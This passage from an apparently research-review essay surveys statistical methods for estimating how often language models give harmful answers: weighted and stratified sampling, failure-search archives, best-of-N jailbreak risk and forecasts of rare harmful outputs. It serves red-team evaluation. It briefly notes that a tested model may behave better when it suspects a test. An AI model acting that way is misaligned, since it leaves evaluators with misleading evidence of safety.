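With 50 draws, the evaluator will almost certainly miss the one failure outside the suspects and report a rate of about 4%. In roughly one run out of 180, the evaluator will draw that failure, which adds 90/50 to the estimate and pushes it above 180%. Across runs, the estimates average 5%, as they should in theory, but neither estimate is useful. The variance is 19 times that of simple random sampling.

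The effective sample size measures this problem. *Population Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2020) explains that it is the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same variance, and that it equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 49 of the 50 draws are suspects and one isn't, the effective sample size is about 1.1.

A standard error computed from the same run may be small even when the estimate is wrong. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single run by resampling its weighted results, and after 100 labels their intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time in most runs. But resampling can't reveal a heavy weight that the evaluator hasn't drawn. In most runs of the example, it would give a small standard error around the wrong value of 4%.

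Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found this instability in practice. They tried LURE on models that write out their answers instead of choosing a label, using two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty. Neither version beat uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights given to questions that are hard for the tested model but on which the surrogate's uncertainty is low. Such questions were common, and each gets a low probability of selection and a weight that can dominate the estimate.

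They therefore return to sampling by region. Their surrogate answers each question ten times, and they sort the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of those answers varies. They then split the budget by Neyman's formula, using the surrogate's consistency in place of the unknown p_h, and draw questions at random within each group.

| Benchmark | Labels needed, uniform sampling | Labels needed, approximate Neyman | Saving |
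|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving in labels was 22.9%. With a budget of 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. On MMLU-Redux, the method cut the error by an average of 16%, and an ideal allocation based on the true variances would have cut it by 17%. These reductions are close to the 18% in the chatbot example, so gains may normally be modest when there are only a handful of regions.

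The design is also more cautious than the name "Neyman" suggests. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which is never more than 0.5 for a yes-or-no result. The most uncertain group can therefore have at most 1.67 times the sampling rate of the most certain one, whereas the overconfident surrogate in the pool of 100 prompts produced a ratio of almost 900. The method gives up some precision so that no result can get an extreme weight. All four benchmarks have questions with checkable answers, and Liu and colleagues leave to future work the open-ended generation that a red team's judge has to score.

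A better surrogate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) study a developer who wants to know whether an update made a model more or less accurate. An automated judge assesses every prompt, and humans label a few until the evidence is conclusive. Applied to single prompts, Neyman allocation rarely selects those on which the judge is confident. But if the judge is 99% sure and turns out to be wrong, the error is large, and it gets a large weight because the prompt was unlikely to be selected. A test that guarantees a low rate of wrong decisions has to allow for such errors even if none occur. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, Neyman allocation needed more human labels. Zhou and colleagues instead set a minimum probability of selecting each prompt, in proportion to the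 judge's largest possible error on it. This design needed fewer labels than every other method they tested.

The surrogate can also reduce the variance of the estimate without biasing it. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each observed loss by subtracting a fixed multiple of its predicted loss minus the pool's average prediction. These adjustments average to zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are bad. The best multiple reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the weighted estimate and the adjustment. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and one of 0.9 removes 81%. A badly chosen multiple increases the variance. The experiments used tabular data and images, so the size of the gain for language models is unknown.

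### How strong a plain random subset is

Developers often run only a small subset of a benchmark to save computing time, and researchers have built many methods for choosing the subset. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) compared several of these methods with random choice on 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over subsets of 2% to 50% of each benchmark.

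| Method | Text (44 benchmarks) | Multimodal (16) | Agents (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

Random choice beat two of these elaborate methods and nearly matched a third. Choosing questions deliberately helps most when the subset is tiny. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that TinyBenchmarks beat random choice with 10 questions from the MMLU knowledge test, but it could reliably rank two models only if they differed by at least 12.5 points. With 500 questions, both methods could separate models two points apart.

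Random sampling does occasionally produce a very unrepresentative subset. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be too easy raises all their scores at once, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. *HoloCosm* (2026) notes that this matters because developers fix one subset and reuse it for every model. Ling and colleagues' BestRand method draws many random subsets from a larger random pool and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average for the pool. This removes most of the unrepresentative subsets, but it also changes each question's chance of selection by an amount that nobody calculates, so the plain average is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. A red team could avoid reusing an unrepresentative subset by drawing a fresh random sample for each release.

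### The Bayesian reply

Unbiased estimates equal the true rate on average over many samples, but the evaluator has only one sample. Suppose the evaluator of the chatbot, whose true failure rate is 1.5%, can run only 15 probes and draws them at random. There is an 80% chance that none of them produces a failure, which gives an estimate of 0%. Otherwise the estimate is at least 6.7%, so no possible sample gives an estimate close to the true rate. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points.

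The evaluator's priors for the three regions imply an overall rate of 1.5%, give or take 1.0 point, before the first probe. If those priors are sound, they are as informative as about 150 random probes, and leaving them out of the estimate wastes that information. A Bayesian would accept a bias of one point to cut the standard error from three points to one. *ProEval*'s advantage over active testing with 7 to 20 answers supports this, at least when scores from similar models are available.

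According to Farquhar and colleagues, David MacKay dismissed the bias from selective sampling in 1992 on the Bayesian principle that a posterior depends only on the results, not on how the experimenter chose the measurements. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this principle is controversial and that the argument needs a statistical model that fits the facts.

Mathematical results support both sides. The error of a random sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as many probes make it about three times smaller. *Black-box Importance Sampling* (2016) reviews results showing that the error of a Bayesian estimate can shrink in proportion to 1/n^((1+α)/2), where α reflects how well the surrogate can fit the true scores. With α = 1, ten times as many probes would make the error ten times smaller. But *Parametric Learning and Monte Carlo Optimization* (2007) points out that for some functions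 the Bayesian estimate is both biased and more variable than the weighted one. Similarly, Berrada and colleagues used surrogates that took little compute and found that estimates taken directly from the surrogate's predictions were clearly worse than LURE in most of their comparisons.

The strongest results for information gain over random choice come from a different problem, finding the best of many models. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain to do this with up to 81.8% fewer labels than the best rival method. Finding the best model doesn't require estimating how often any of them fails, so the method can concentrate on questions where the leading candidates disagree.

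For estimating a failure rate, the Bayesian reply is stronger when the evaluator can run only a few probes. With 15 random probes, the chatbot's priors would supply about 90% of the information in a combined estimate. With 1,000, they would supply about 13%, and the evaluator could leave them out without losing much precision.

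## Whether a search for failures can also give a failure rate

Bayesian estimates and weighted samples both produce a failure rate, while a quality-diversity search produces an archive. A developer who has spent the whole budget on such a search may still want to know how often the model fails.

Suppose a search makes 500 tries in every cell of its grid, and suppose, generously, that each try is an independent random draw from the cell. If a try fails with probability p, the search finds at least one failure in the cell with probability

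1 − (1 − p)^500

For p = 1% this is 99.3%, and for p = 50% it is practically 100%. Suppose two models are tested on a grid of 100 equally common cells. The safer model fails 1% of the time in every cell, and the other fails 50% of the time. The archives will contain about 99 failing cells for the safer model and 100 for the other, although users of the other model get 50 times as many harmful answers.

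The count of failures found also grows with the budget, even when the model stays the same. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this with single prompts instead of cells. They gave two small, older models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, collecting 5 answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% both times, while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290.

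A log of every try would show about 5 failures in a cell of the safer model and 250 in a cell of the other, but those counts would give reliable failure rates only if the tries were random draws from the cell. A real search makes new prompts by altering ones it has kept, so its tries aren't random, and even mild selection distorts a rate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates samples in which answers that people had rejected were about twice as likely to be selected as the rest, then analyses them as if they were random. The bias persisted as the budget grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. If 5% of answers are failures and each is twice as likely to be selected as other answers, failures will make up about 9.5% of the sample, however large the sample is.

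### What a covered grid can certify

An archive might still support a weaker claim, such as an upper limit on the harm that remains after a repair. Shihab and Afrin work out which claims of this kind hold. They studied reward models that grade reasoning. In their study, a failure is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its grade, and its severity is how much the grade rises.

They separate three kinds of coverage that are easy to confuse:

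- A cell is *visited* if the search has scored at least one valid edit in it.
- A cell is *exploited* if the search has found a failure in it.
- A cell is *repaired* if, after retraining, somebody has established an upper limit on the worst severity left in it.

If a new search finds no failures in a cell, that is evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't establish such a limit. Exploited coverage also depends on the search method. With the same model and the same budget per problem, random edits and an exhaustive run through the grid each found failures in 12 of the 25 cells, MAP-Elites in 10, and a search for the single worst failure in 3.

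Only repaired coverage supports a guarantee. Let ρ be the repaired fraction of the grid, ε the limit established for the repaired cells, U the worst severity in the other cells before the repair, and ζ the most that the repair worsened any of those other cells. Then

average over cells of the worst severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

and at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. Shihab and Afrin also give a version that weights each cell by its share of use, which makes the left side look more like a failure rate.

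The resemblance is weak because the formula uses the worst prompt in each cell, not the typical one. When an answer can only pass or fail, a cell's worst severity is 1 if any prompt in it can fail. The weighted upper bound on the overall failure rate is then the share of use in cells that nobody has shown to be free of failures. Every region of the three-region chatbot has some failures, so its bound would be 100%, while its true rate is 1.5%.

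The covered fraction alone can't limit the severity of the worst cell. If every cell starts with the same severity and all but one are repaired perfectly, the covered fraction can be arbitrarily close to 100% on a large enough grid, but the worst remaining severity is unchanged.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst is 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and an ideal repair reduced the severity of every cell the search reached to 0.0167. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining severity stayed at 0.95. At 96% coverage it was still 0.62, and with one cell left unexplored it was 0.15. By contrast, the formula limits the average severity to about 0.04 at 96% coverage.

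Bounding the worst case also requires that severity change smoothly between attacks. Suppose two attacks a distance d apart differ in severity by at most L·d, every possible attack lies within a distance r of a checked one, and no checked attack has a severity above ε. Then no possible attack has a severity above ε + L·r.

Shihab and Afrin put figures from a real reward model into this formula. The result was 0.48 whether they checked 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells, because at least one type of edit remained far from anything checked, so r didn't shrink. Checking all 25 cells reduced the result to 0.02. They don't present either number as a guarantee, partly because their L is only the steepest change they observed. For harmful requests to a chatbot, L would probably be very large, since rewording a request can change its failure probability so much.

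### Whether a surrogate finds varied failures

The reverse question is whether a method built to learn about failure rates also finds a good variety of failures. *ProEval* uses the same Gaussian process for both tasks but chooses prompts by different rules. In its tests of failure discovery, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100 questions per run, either from an existing pool or newly written by Gemini 3 Pro. The questions imitated StrategyQA and the school mathematics of GSM8K, and a wrong answer counted as a failure.

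The surrogate picked questions that the model would probably get wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro used them as a guide to write harder ones with the same features. Another version also assigned each new question a topic, favouring topics that had produced failures or that it had rarely tried. The table gives the share of questions that the model got wrong and a diversity score for the questions. Where there are two numbers, the first is for plain embeddings and the second is for adjusted ones.

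| How the questions were chosen | StrategyQA, failures | StrategyQA, diversity | GSM8K, failures | GSM8K, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the pool, at random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| From the pool, by surrogate | 48.0%, 46.0% | 0.54, 0.51 | 30.0%, 28.0% | 0.55, 0.58 |
| Written without guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Written on random topics | 20.0% | 0.71 | 5.3% | 0.73 |
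| Written from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Written from surrogate's examples | 40.3%, 33.0% | 0.71, 0.73 | 27.7%, 20.7% | 0.73, 0.72 |
| Written from surrogate's examples, with topics | 26.0%, 33.0% | 0.74, 0.73 | 31.3%, 20.7% | 0.73, 0.73 |

Guidance by the surrogate roughly tripled or quadrupled the failures on the mathematics questions, but the result on StrategyQA was mixed. There, unguided writing produced failures 30.3% of the time, more often than one of the two versions with topics and slightly less often than the other.

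The variety isn't due to the surrogate either. Questions written from randomly chosen examples scored 0.74 and 0.75 for variety, at least as high as any guided by the surrogate. The score also can't separate the best methods, because its formula halves one of its two components, which limits it to 0.75. The surrogate did raise the number of failures with little loss of variety, which is still useful to a red team.

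The share of failures also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. With the same target and no guidance, the share on StrategyQA was 30.3% when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, 15.1% with GPT-5 and 6.5% with Gemma 3. Guidance at least doubled the share for every writer except Gemini 3 Pro. Unguided writing may therefore have done so well in the main test because the writer was unusually good. None of these percentages estimates how often Gemini 2.5 Flash fails its users.

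These tests used the rule that looks for failures. *ProEval* doesn't report how many failures its estimation rule found. That rule may have found few, like the exploration rule that Moss and colleagues tested.

The better approach may depend on how many questions can be asked. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 benchmark questions by which of 18 models failed them, then tested how quickly different ways of picking questions could rank a model's weakest groups. Rankings were scored by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. With 50 questions, a coverage rule that guaranteed some questions from every group scored 0.81, compared with 0.66 for picking the most uncertain questions, 0.58 for an information-based rule and 0.34 for random choice. With 500 questions, picking by uncertainty scored 1.00, ahead of the information-based rule at 0.94 and the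 coverage rule at 0.82.

The information-based rule scored zero with 25 questions or fewer. It chose questions that were informative about a model's overall ability, which the test didn't measure. Saban's experiment selected questions from fixed benchmarks and measured a ranking, so it supports spreading a small budget widely but doesn't show that any of the rules gives accurate failure rates.

### Sampling after the search

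A team can use an archive to estimate a failure rate by treating each cell of the grid as a stratum. It would sort a large collection of real user prompts into the cells and record each cell's share of use. It would then test the model on random prompts from every cell, drawing more where the search found failures, and average the cells' failure rates, weighted by their shares of use. The archive's own prompts would only guide where to draw more samples and would not count toward the estimate.

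Suppose a team has 1,000 probes and uses 500 to search for failures. The cells where it finds failures make up 10% of use and fail 10% of the time, while the rest fail 0.1% of the time, so the overall rate is 1.09%. If the team splits the other 500 probes evenly between the two groups of cells, the standard error is 0.26 percentage points. Using all 1,000 probes as a simple random sample would give a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, so the team gets a more precise estimate from half the probes and also has the failures from the search.

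The search might also mislead the team about which cells fail most. If the cells where it found failures fail no more often than the others, the same plan has a standard error of 0.59, nearly twice that of simple random sampling. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the team samples every cell. If the team skips the cells where the search found nothing, the estimate in this case will average about a tenth of the true rate. The example also understates how many probes a search needs, since the archive searches described earlier used thousands, not 500.

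In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) combined a search with weighted sampling on language models. They used mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed, giving about 100,000 versions of each, and found that errors clustered on particular values. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from versions in which a certain fraction was 2/7.

Kim and colleagues start with random versions of a problem and look at which values appear in the failures. They make those values more likely in the next round, and after ten rounds the sampling distribution is concentrated on likely failures. They then mix the original distribution back in, at 10% to 50%, so that every version can still be selected. When the original distribution makes up 10% of the mix, no result can have a weight above 10 in the final estimate.

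The method needed up to 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling for the same precision, but that case was exceptional. With the 10% mix, 40 of the 52 combinations that Kim and colleagues report saved less than a factor of five, and a few saved nothing. Savings were largest where failures were rare and tightly clustered. They also counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out occasional errors. The factor of 156 came from votes over 16 answers, and it fell to 1.06 with 4 answers. Chatbot users usually get one answer, so a red team should expect savings nearer the low end. The search phase alone used at least 5,000 questions.

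Kim and colleagues draw each question with a known probability, so they can count results from the search phase towards the estimate. This avoids the waste that Renganathan and Booth criticize in designs that search first and estimate afterwards. An archive search usually can't do the same, because the probability of generating a given prompt is very hard to calculate. It depends on the chance that a language model would write a particular mutation of a particular parent, summed over all the routes to that prompt.

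### The missing comparison

No published study seems to give an archive search and an estimation method the same language model and budget, then score both on how accurately they estimate the failure rate and how varied the failures they find are. Most comparisons score only how well methods find failures. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which studies models that predict how an environment will change, gave each method 64 queries. Random search found a sufficiently bad failure in 10.9% of runs, a Gaussian-process rule in 40.6%, and the paper's own method in 54.7%. The paper warns that the random-search figure doesn't estimate how common failures are in deployment. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides its budget between exploring new topics and varying questions that have already caused failures. Its error rates are calculated only over questions generated by its own search.

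The nearest precedent comes from software engineering, where testers have long distinguished tests meant to find bugs from tests meant to estimate reliability in use. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method meant to do both. DeepEST usually picks tests related to ones that showed signs of trouble, but it makes a fifth of its draws at random, and it corrects the estimate for the unequal selection probabilities. On image classifiers, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, and its estimates were about as accurate.

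Three years later, a broader comparison by the same researchers was less favourable to their method, DeepEST. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on the same networks, with 200 tests each. On handwritten digits, random sampling found an average of 14.6 errors. DeepEST, guided by the classifier's confidence, found 80.5, but its estimates of accuracy were significantly worse. Drawing images with probability proportional to the classifier's uncertainty found about 70 errors, with estimates comparable to those from random sampling.

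On a harder set of photographs, that method also lost accuracy, while stratified sampling stayed accurate and found 109 errors, compared with 78 for random sampling. Another method chose a region at random, favouring doubtful ones, and then drew an image from it. Its estimates jumped whenever the classifier was confident and wrong. These results favour fixing the number of draws from each cell when a team samples an archive. But all eight methods sampled from a fixed set, so the study doesn't show how an archive search would compare.

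An experiment to settle this question would need a model that takes little compute to run and a large pool of real user prompts. Researchers would first run the model on the whole pool and judge every answer to find the true failure rate overall and in each region. They would then test MAP-Elites, Bayesian quadrature, stratified random sampling, and a search followed by sampling, using the same judge and the same number of probes for each. Repeating the comparison with 300, 3,000 and 30,000 probes would show whether the methods' ranking changes with the budget, as it did in Saban's test. Each method would need many runs because archives vary so much by chance.

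The researchers would score each method on the error of its estimated failure rate, how often its stated interval contained the true rate, and how many different kinds of failure it found. For a fair comparison, they would have to define those kinds by features that no method had used to choose its probes. If the combined design estimated the rate about as well as stratified sampling and found nearly as many kinds of failure as MAP-Elites, a red team would have little reason to choose between finding failures and measuring their rate. If it did clearly worse at both, a team would do better to keep a separate budget for each.

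## What any choice of probes can say about rare failures

Most of the failures discussed so far were common enough for a few hundred probes to find some. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 random probes have a 90% chance of finding no failures. The evaluator then has to work out what they can conclude about the failure rate from that result.

### The value of a clean result

Kaur calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at an unacceptable rate p_u. Under the other, it fails at a safer rate p_s, usually set at half of p_u because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The chance that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)^n, so a clean result multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by the likelihood ratio

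[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 leaves the evaluator's beliefs unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 is a tenfold update towards the safer rate.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful requests. Suppose an evaluator thinks that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and the model passes all 520. That result is 0.07 times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 0.5% rate, so the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to 7%. Only 458 passes would have been needed to shift the odds tenfold. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, passing all 520 is 0.77 times as likely at the worse rate, and its probability falls only to 44%.

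| Worse rate (the safer rate is half) | Chance of 520 safe answers at the worse rate | Belief in the worse rate afterwards, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 50% | 460,514 |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts to test for. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone could feasibly run. At a failure rate of 0.001%, even 100,000 clean answers wouldn't halve the odds.

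A clean result always supports an upper limit on the failure rate. If all 520 answers are safe, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on prompts of this kind is below 0.57%. (For n answers, all safe, the limit is roughly 3/n.) That limit may be low enough when the failure is mild rudeness, but not when it is help with a weapon.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure in 520 prompts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the single failure is stronger evidence, with 0.63 bits against 0.38. At 1%, the clean result is stronger, with 3.8 bits against 2.8, but both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 answers, so finding only one suggests a lower rate.

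Choosing probes cleverly can help a lot, but only by raising the rates that the test compares. Suppose all of a model's failures lie in a region that makes up 5% of use, so that overall rates of 0.1% and 0.05% become 2% and 1% inside it. If the evaluator sends all 520 probes there and gets no failures, the odds shift nearly 200-fold toward the lower rate. It would take about 10,500 random probes from all use, also with no failures, to match that. But the evaluator has to know where the failures are. If they lie elsewhere, the 520 probes will probably still find none, and they give no information about the other 95% of use.

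The judge's false alarms are also a problem in large tests. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would flag about 46 of the 46,049 answers in the table, and a person would have to recheck them before anyone could say the test found no failures.

### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula applies to any way of testing a model, including a whole red-team campaign treated as a single trial. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it breaks a safe one. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

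Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If a campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five in a row that find nothing multiply the odds by less than eight. If it breaks 90% of both, finding nothing is no evidence of safety.

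The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all three cases, so an evaluator can't judge from that rate alone how informative a campaign is. This also holds when the attack succeeds. A success in the first kind of campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, while a success in the second raises them by only 6%.

To measure q₁, a team has to run its procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red team breaks them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough. If the tested model behaves better when it suspects a test, the q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high, and a clean result will be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

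Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may benefit from the conclusion that one skilled campaign can be worth thousands of benchmark prompts. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but no one has shown that a real campaign separates safe and unsafe models as well as the one in the example.

### More prompts or more tries per prompt

An evaluator who can afford 10,000 answers could try 10,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts ten times each. For the overall failure rate R, the better choice follows from a standard formula. With K random prompts and n tries per prompt, the variance of the estimate is

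[R(1 − R) / (nK)] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two tries of the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts are equally likely to fail, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. The second bracket is smallest when n = 1, so new prompts are better than repeats.

Kaur uses the same bracketed term for prompts written from a shared template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the term equals 3.4, so a benchmark of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent ones.

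Repeating prompts becomes worthwhile when new ones take a lot of resources to produce. If writing and checking a prompt takes as many resources as c tries, the best number of tries per prompt is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.2 and c = 10, that is about six.

They are also necessary when the evaluator wants to know what happens if users keep trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the share that succeeds is then approximately

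1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The speed at which risk grows depends on α, and one try per request can't reveal it. For example, Beta(0.4, 4) and Beta(4, 40) both have an average success rate of 9.1%, so single tries can't tell them apart. After 1,000 attempts, 89% of requests would have succeeded under the first distribution and practically all of them under the second.

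In a simulation with 10,000 answers and true values of 0.4 and 4, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests. They also compared splits on real data, using 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two older models and two judges. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the predicted success rates.

| Total answers | 40 requests | 80 requests | 159 requests |
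|---|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 3.46 (20 tries each) | 2.98 (10 tries each) | 3.42 (5 tries each) |
| About 8,000 | 2.27 (200 tries each) | 2.19 (100 tries each) | 2.15 (50 tries each) |

(The paper labels these budgets 8,000 and 80,000, but multiplying requests by tries gives a tenth of that.)

With about 8,000 answers, the best split used every available request and tried each one 50 times, but the other splits in that row did almost as well. With only 800 answers, the best split used more than 40 requests and tried each one more than five times.

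The method predicts well when the extrapolation is moderate. From 100 tries per request, its estimates of the success rate after 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for a calculation that treated each request's observed success rate as exact. But the Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in only nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, because it gives no request a success probability of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for requests that never succeed.

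Repeating a prompt measures the risk of only one wording, and another wording of the same request can be much riskier. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, one query had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model, while the worst of its 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. An evaluator could have sampled the original wording 10,000 times without seeing a harmful answer.

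### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test 1,000 queries before release and then receive millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, forecasts how bad the worst of those later queries will be. The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a label of safe or unsafe, because two queries that both got safe answers may have probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred.

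Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. For many kinds of distribution, the transformed level

ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n))

rises in a nearly straight line against log n once n is large. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it.

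The exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability therefore shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that this probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. Both are far higher than the 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 tested queries.

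The main experiment used 100 to 1,000 machine-written queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low, which is usually the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

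To save computing time, these tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can compute directly from the model. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries, and was right 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to allocate a red team's budget. The team wanted to find the single query with the highest elicitation probability, and could generate queries with a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a better one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The researchers used forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries per model to predict which model would do better with the remaining budget. The predictions were correct in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more frequent winner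 would have been correct in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were correct 79% of the time. The advantage was modest, but it was largest where a wrong choice would matter most.

The extrapolation assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers, and that the ten highest probabilities already follow the straight line. If a rare type of query behaves quite differently and the test set contained none, the fitted line won't reflect it. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked were for about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on a pattern that nobody has verified at that scale.

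*Estimating Tail Risks* tests a related forecast on 7,725 reworded queries, using 30% of them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this test was easier because a random split would have put versions of nearly every original query in both parts, and because the second part was only about twice as large as the first.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Some harmful answers appear only once in 10,000 or more tries, even when the prompt stays the same. Researchers can estimate their probability by sampling from an altered copy of the model, called the proposal, that fails more often. They weight each failure by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the proposal's, which is the same inverse weighting used for unevenly drawn prompts.

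In *Estimating Tail Risks*, this importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The savings can be larger for rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the proposal instead of adjusting the model while it ran. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, they report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times, including the cost of training. Each event was the appearance of a particular piece of text in the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so no judge was needed. Even then, 95% of the estimates typically fell only within a factor of 16 of the truth.

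The weighted estimate is reliable only if the proposal produces every form of failure that the original does. Suppose a model's failures take two forms, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the proposal produces the first form half the time and the second form never. The weighted estimate will settle at one in 20,000, which is half the true rate, and more samples will make it look more precise without correcting it.

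Mixing in some answers from the original model, as Kim and colleagues did with prompts, makes the estimate unbiased. But if 100 of 1,000 answers come from that model, 99.5% of runs will still miss the second form, and the few that catch it will give an estimate that is far too high.

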